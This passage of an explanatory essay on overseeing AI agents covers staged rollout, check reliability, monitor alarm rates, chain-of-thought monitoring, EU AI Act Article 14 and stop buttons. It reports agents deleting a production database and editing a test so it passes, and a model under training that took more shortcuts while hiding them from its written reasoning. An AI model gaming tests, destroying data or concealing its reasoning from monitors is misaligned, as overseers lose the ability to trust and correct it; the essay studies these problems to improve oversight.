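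Markets are unusual because software can compare prices and positions with a limit. Laboratory interlocks can do the same with temperatures. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database made a single call that cost nothing, so a limit on spending or on the number of calls wouldn't have stopped it. A company has to forbid that kind of action outright or build in a delay, as the hosting provider did afterwards. There is also no obvious number a company could monitor to tell that an agent is about to send a client an insulting email.

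### When nobody can judge the partial work

People can oversee a run without understanding the middle of it, as they did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts vetted the statement beforehand, and Lean checked the proof afterwards. In other fields, a team can write down before the run what would count as success and have someone who understands the need approve it. The team also has to keep the agent from editing the test, which Lena's agent did with the discount codes.

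How good the final check has to be depends on how often the agent fails. Let *q* be the share of runs with a correct result and *f* the share of wrong results that the check lets through. If the check accepts every correct result, then

share of accepted results that are wrong = (1 − q)·f / (q + (1 − q)·f)

| Correct runs (q) | Wrong results that pass (f) | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
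| 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 5% | 13% |
| 25% | 30% | 47% |

The same check is much less trustworthy when the task is hard, because most of the attempts it tests are wrong. Rerunning the agent until something passes doesn't help much if the check is poor. Proof search can work with a tiny success rate because Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs.

Few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. A lawyer can confirm that every case cited in a brief exists, but can't check in the same way whether the argument will persuade a judge.

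A check can also test for the wrong thing. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for Knight, it criticised the firm for reviewing its safeguards mostly by listing them and making sure they worked as intended, instead of considering what might happen if the router malfunctioned.

Checking only at the end is expensive as well. If each run costs $10,000 and one in four succeeds, a correct result costs $40,000 on average. Proof blueprints reduce this waste by letting software check parts of the work separately. A precisely fixed goal is also harder to change, so a client who wants something different in the second week may have to pay for a new run.

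### When nobody can undo the actions

Suppose a company wants an agent to delete unused customer accounts. It first has the agent work on a copy of the database and compares the deletions with an employee's list. Then it lets the agent work on 1% of the real accounts, waits, and moves on to 10% and finally the rest. If the agent consistently deletes active accounts by mistake, starting with 1% limits the damage to that share of them.

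Doing the work in stages helps only if each stage lasts long enough for someone to notice a mistake and stop the next one. For example, if an agent is deleting customer records and customers log in once a month, two days without complaints are weak evidence that the deletions were right.

The stage also has to use the part that might fail. Knight released its new code in stages over several days, but the stock exchange programme it was for didn't begin until 1 August, so the early stages had little chance of revealing that one server had been missed.

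Statisticians have a rule of thumb that after *n* cases without an error, people can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. An agent that has handled 300 accounts correctly could still get about one in a hundred wrong. To be equally confident that it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 cases, a company would need 30,000 cases without an error. It can run that many in a simulation, but the rule assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, and simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

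Mitchell and colleagues point out that testers can't list everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to cope with situations nobody planned for. Thorough tests of long runs are also too expensive for most companies. Staged release helps with the first problem because its later stages involve real cases, but the company has to keep monitoring the agent after the last stage.

EU law provides for similar rehearsals. A regulation the EU adopted in July 2026 requires every member state to have at least one "regulatory sandbox", alone or with other states, by August 2027. In a sandbox, companies can test AI systems for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The EU also allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally only if people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The new rules for products such as cars and aircraft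 omit that condition, presumably because nobody can reverse a physical movement.

Some actions, such as sending a takeover offer, can't be done in stages. A company can rehearse every step before the offer is sent, but then it needs a person to approve sending it.

### When there are too many steps to watch

A company can have a second model monitor the agent and alert a person when something looks wrong. Unlike the approval classifiers that judge one action at a time, a monitor can analyze many steps together, so it might flag fifty small refunds to the same customer.

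Harmful steps are usually rare, so false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose agents take 100,000 steps a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes about 1,009 alarms, and at five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 84 person-hours a day. If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1%, there are about 109 alarms, which one person could review in about nine hours. Reducing false alarms would matter much more than catching the tenth harmful step.

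The agent can also choose when to involve a person, as Claude Code does when it stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic recommends training models to recognise when they are uncertain, but that doesn't help with mistakes the agent doesn't suspect. At Knight, for example, one part of the order system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

### Why a model's written reasoning is useful and fragile

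Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so a monitor can spot a problem before the action and sometimes learn the motive. When Lena's agent changed the expected total, it could have been correcting a mistake in the test. If it had written "the test fails, so I'll change the number it expects", there would have been little doubt that it was only trying to make the test pass.

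But a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its actions, and training can weaken the connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

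*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details about the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

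If the 26% means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end. It mentioned 89 of the original 100 in its reasoning and hid 11, but by the end it mentioned 80 and hid 46. A monitor that counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a small improvement, although the model was cheating more and hiding about four times as many shortcuts.

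The likely explanation is that a model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by behaving better or by not writing about what it does, and training rewards both. Google therefore avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. This means developers have to leave some bad reasoning alone and correct the behaviour in other ways.

Even reading a model's reasoning may not be enough. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The models unexpectedly learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this control than any current model, but nobody knew that at its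 release because the test didn't exist yet.

Monitoring in general has known gaps, so a company shouldn't let it replace limits on what the agent is able to do.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. A coding agent or office assistant normally isn't high-risk unless somebody uses it for one of those purposes.

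Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
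- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border authorities.

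The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Does a stop button help if nobody knows when to press it?

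In the timing condition described earlier, a stop button shortens only the time to act, not the time to notice or understand a problem. Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes trying to understand the problem.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to detect anomalies and interpret the system's output, as well as stop it. A company that put a stop button on a system nobody can follow would struggle to argue that its oversight is effective. But the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

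A stop button fails when people can't follow an agent's work and that work affects the world as it goes. For example, an agent might reroute a city's ambulances for reasons the dispatchers can't follow. If the dispatchers wait until they can see harm, they will press the button too late, but if they press it whenever they feel uneasy, they may interrupt a good plan, and stopping ambulances where they are isn't safe. In other cases, it hardly matters that nobody knows when to press the button. If an agent is searching for a proof, a late stop wastes only computing power, and if events move too fast for people to react, an automatic limit can stop the agent.

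One partial remedy is to let the agent's permission expire after an hour, or after a set number of decisions, so that the dispatchers' old routine would take over unless someone renewed the permission. The dispatchers would then have to judge whether the results so far justify continuing, which they can do from arrival times without understanding the agent's reasons. Renewal can become a habit like any other approval, so renewals would have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously.

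### Slow down, verify or hold back?

People disagree about which of these drawbacks to accept. Mitchell and colleagues would rather slow agents down. They argue that people have to assess agents while the agents work, because tests beforehand and reviews afterwards don't catch enough, and that developers should add friction where it helps people think. This is convincing for work that a person could judge with more time. But slowing an agent down doesn't help much with a proof that nobody can read, and a share-trading program that waited for approvals would be useless.

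Anthropic would rely more on monitoring, and on people being able to step in when it matters. It thinks models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". But most of its evidence comes from software, and it concedes that results may differ where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Google's training accident also shows that a monitor can get worse while its readings improve.

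Mitchell and others argue in a 2025 paper, cited in Anthropic's study, that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents at all because the risk grows with the autonomy. One objection is that people make irreversible mistakes too, as in Knight's disaster, which began when a technician forgot a server. Another is that a company can withhold a single permission and keep most of the benefit, for example by letting an agent plan trades but giving it no way to send them.

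Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much harm can occur before anyone finds out. If a limit can keep the loss to an amount the company can bear, as with $3,000 of refunds, verification and monitoring are probably enough. If no limit can do that but a competent person could judge the action, their review is worth the delay. If neither is possible, it seems hard to justify letting the agent take the action.

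The company isn't always the right judge of how much harm is bearable, because the harm can fall on people outside it. Knight's orders moved the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, and some of the people who traded those stocks that morning got worse prices as a result.
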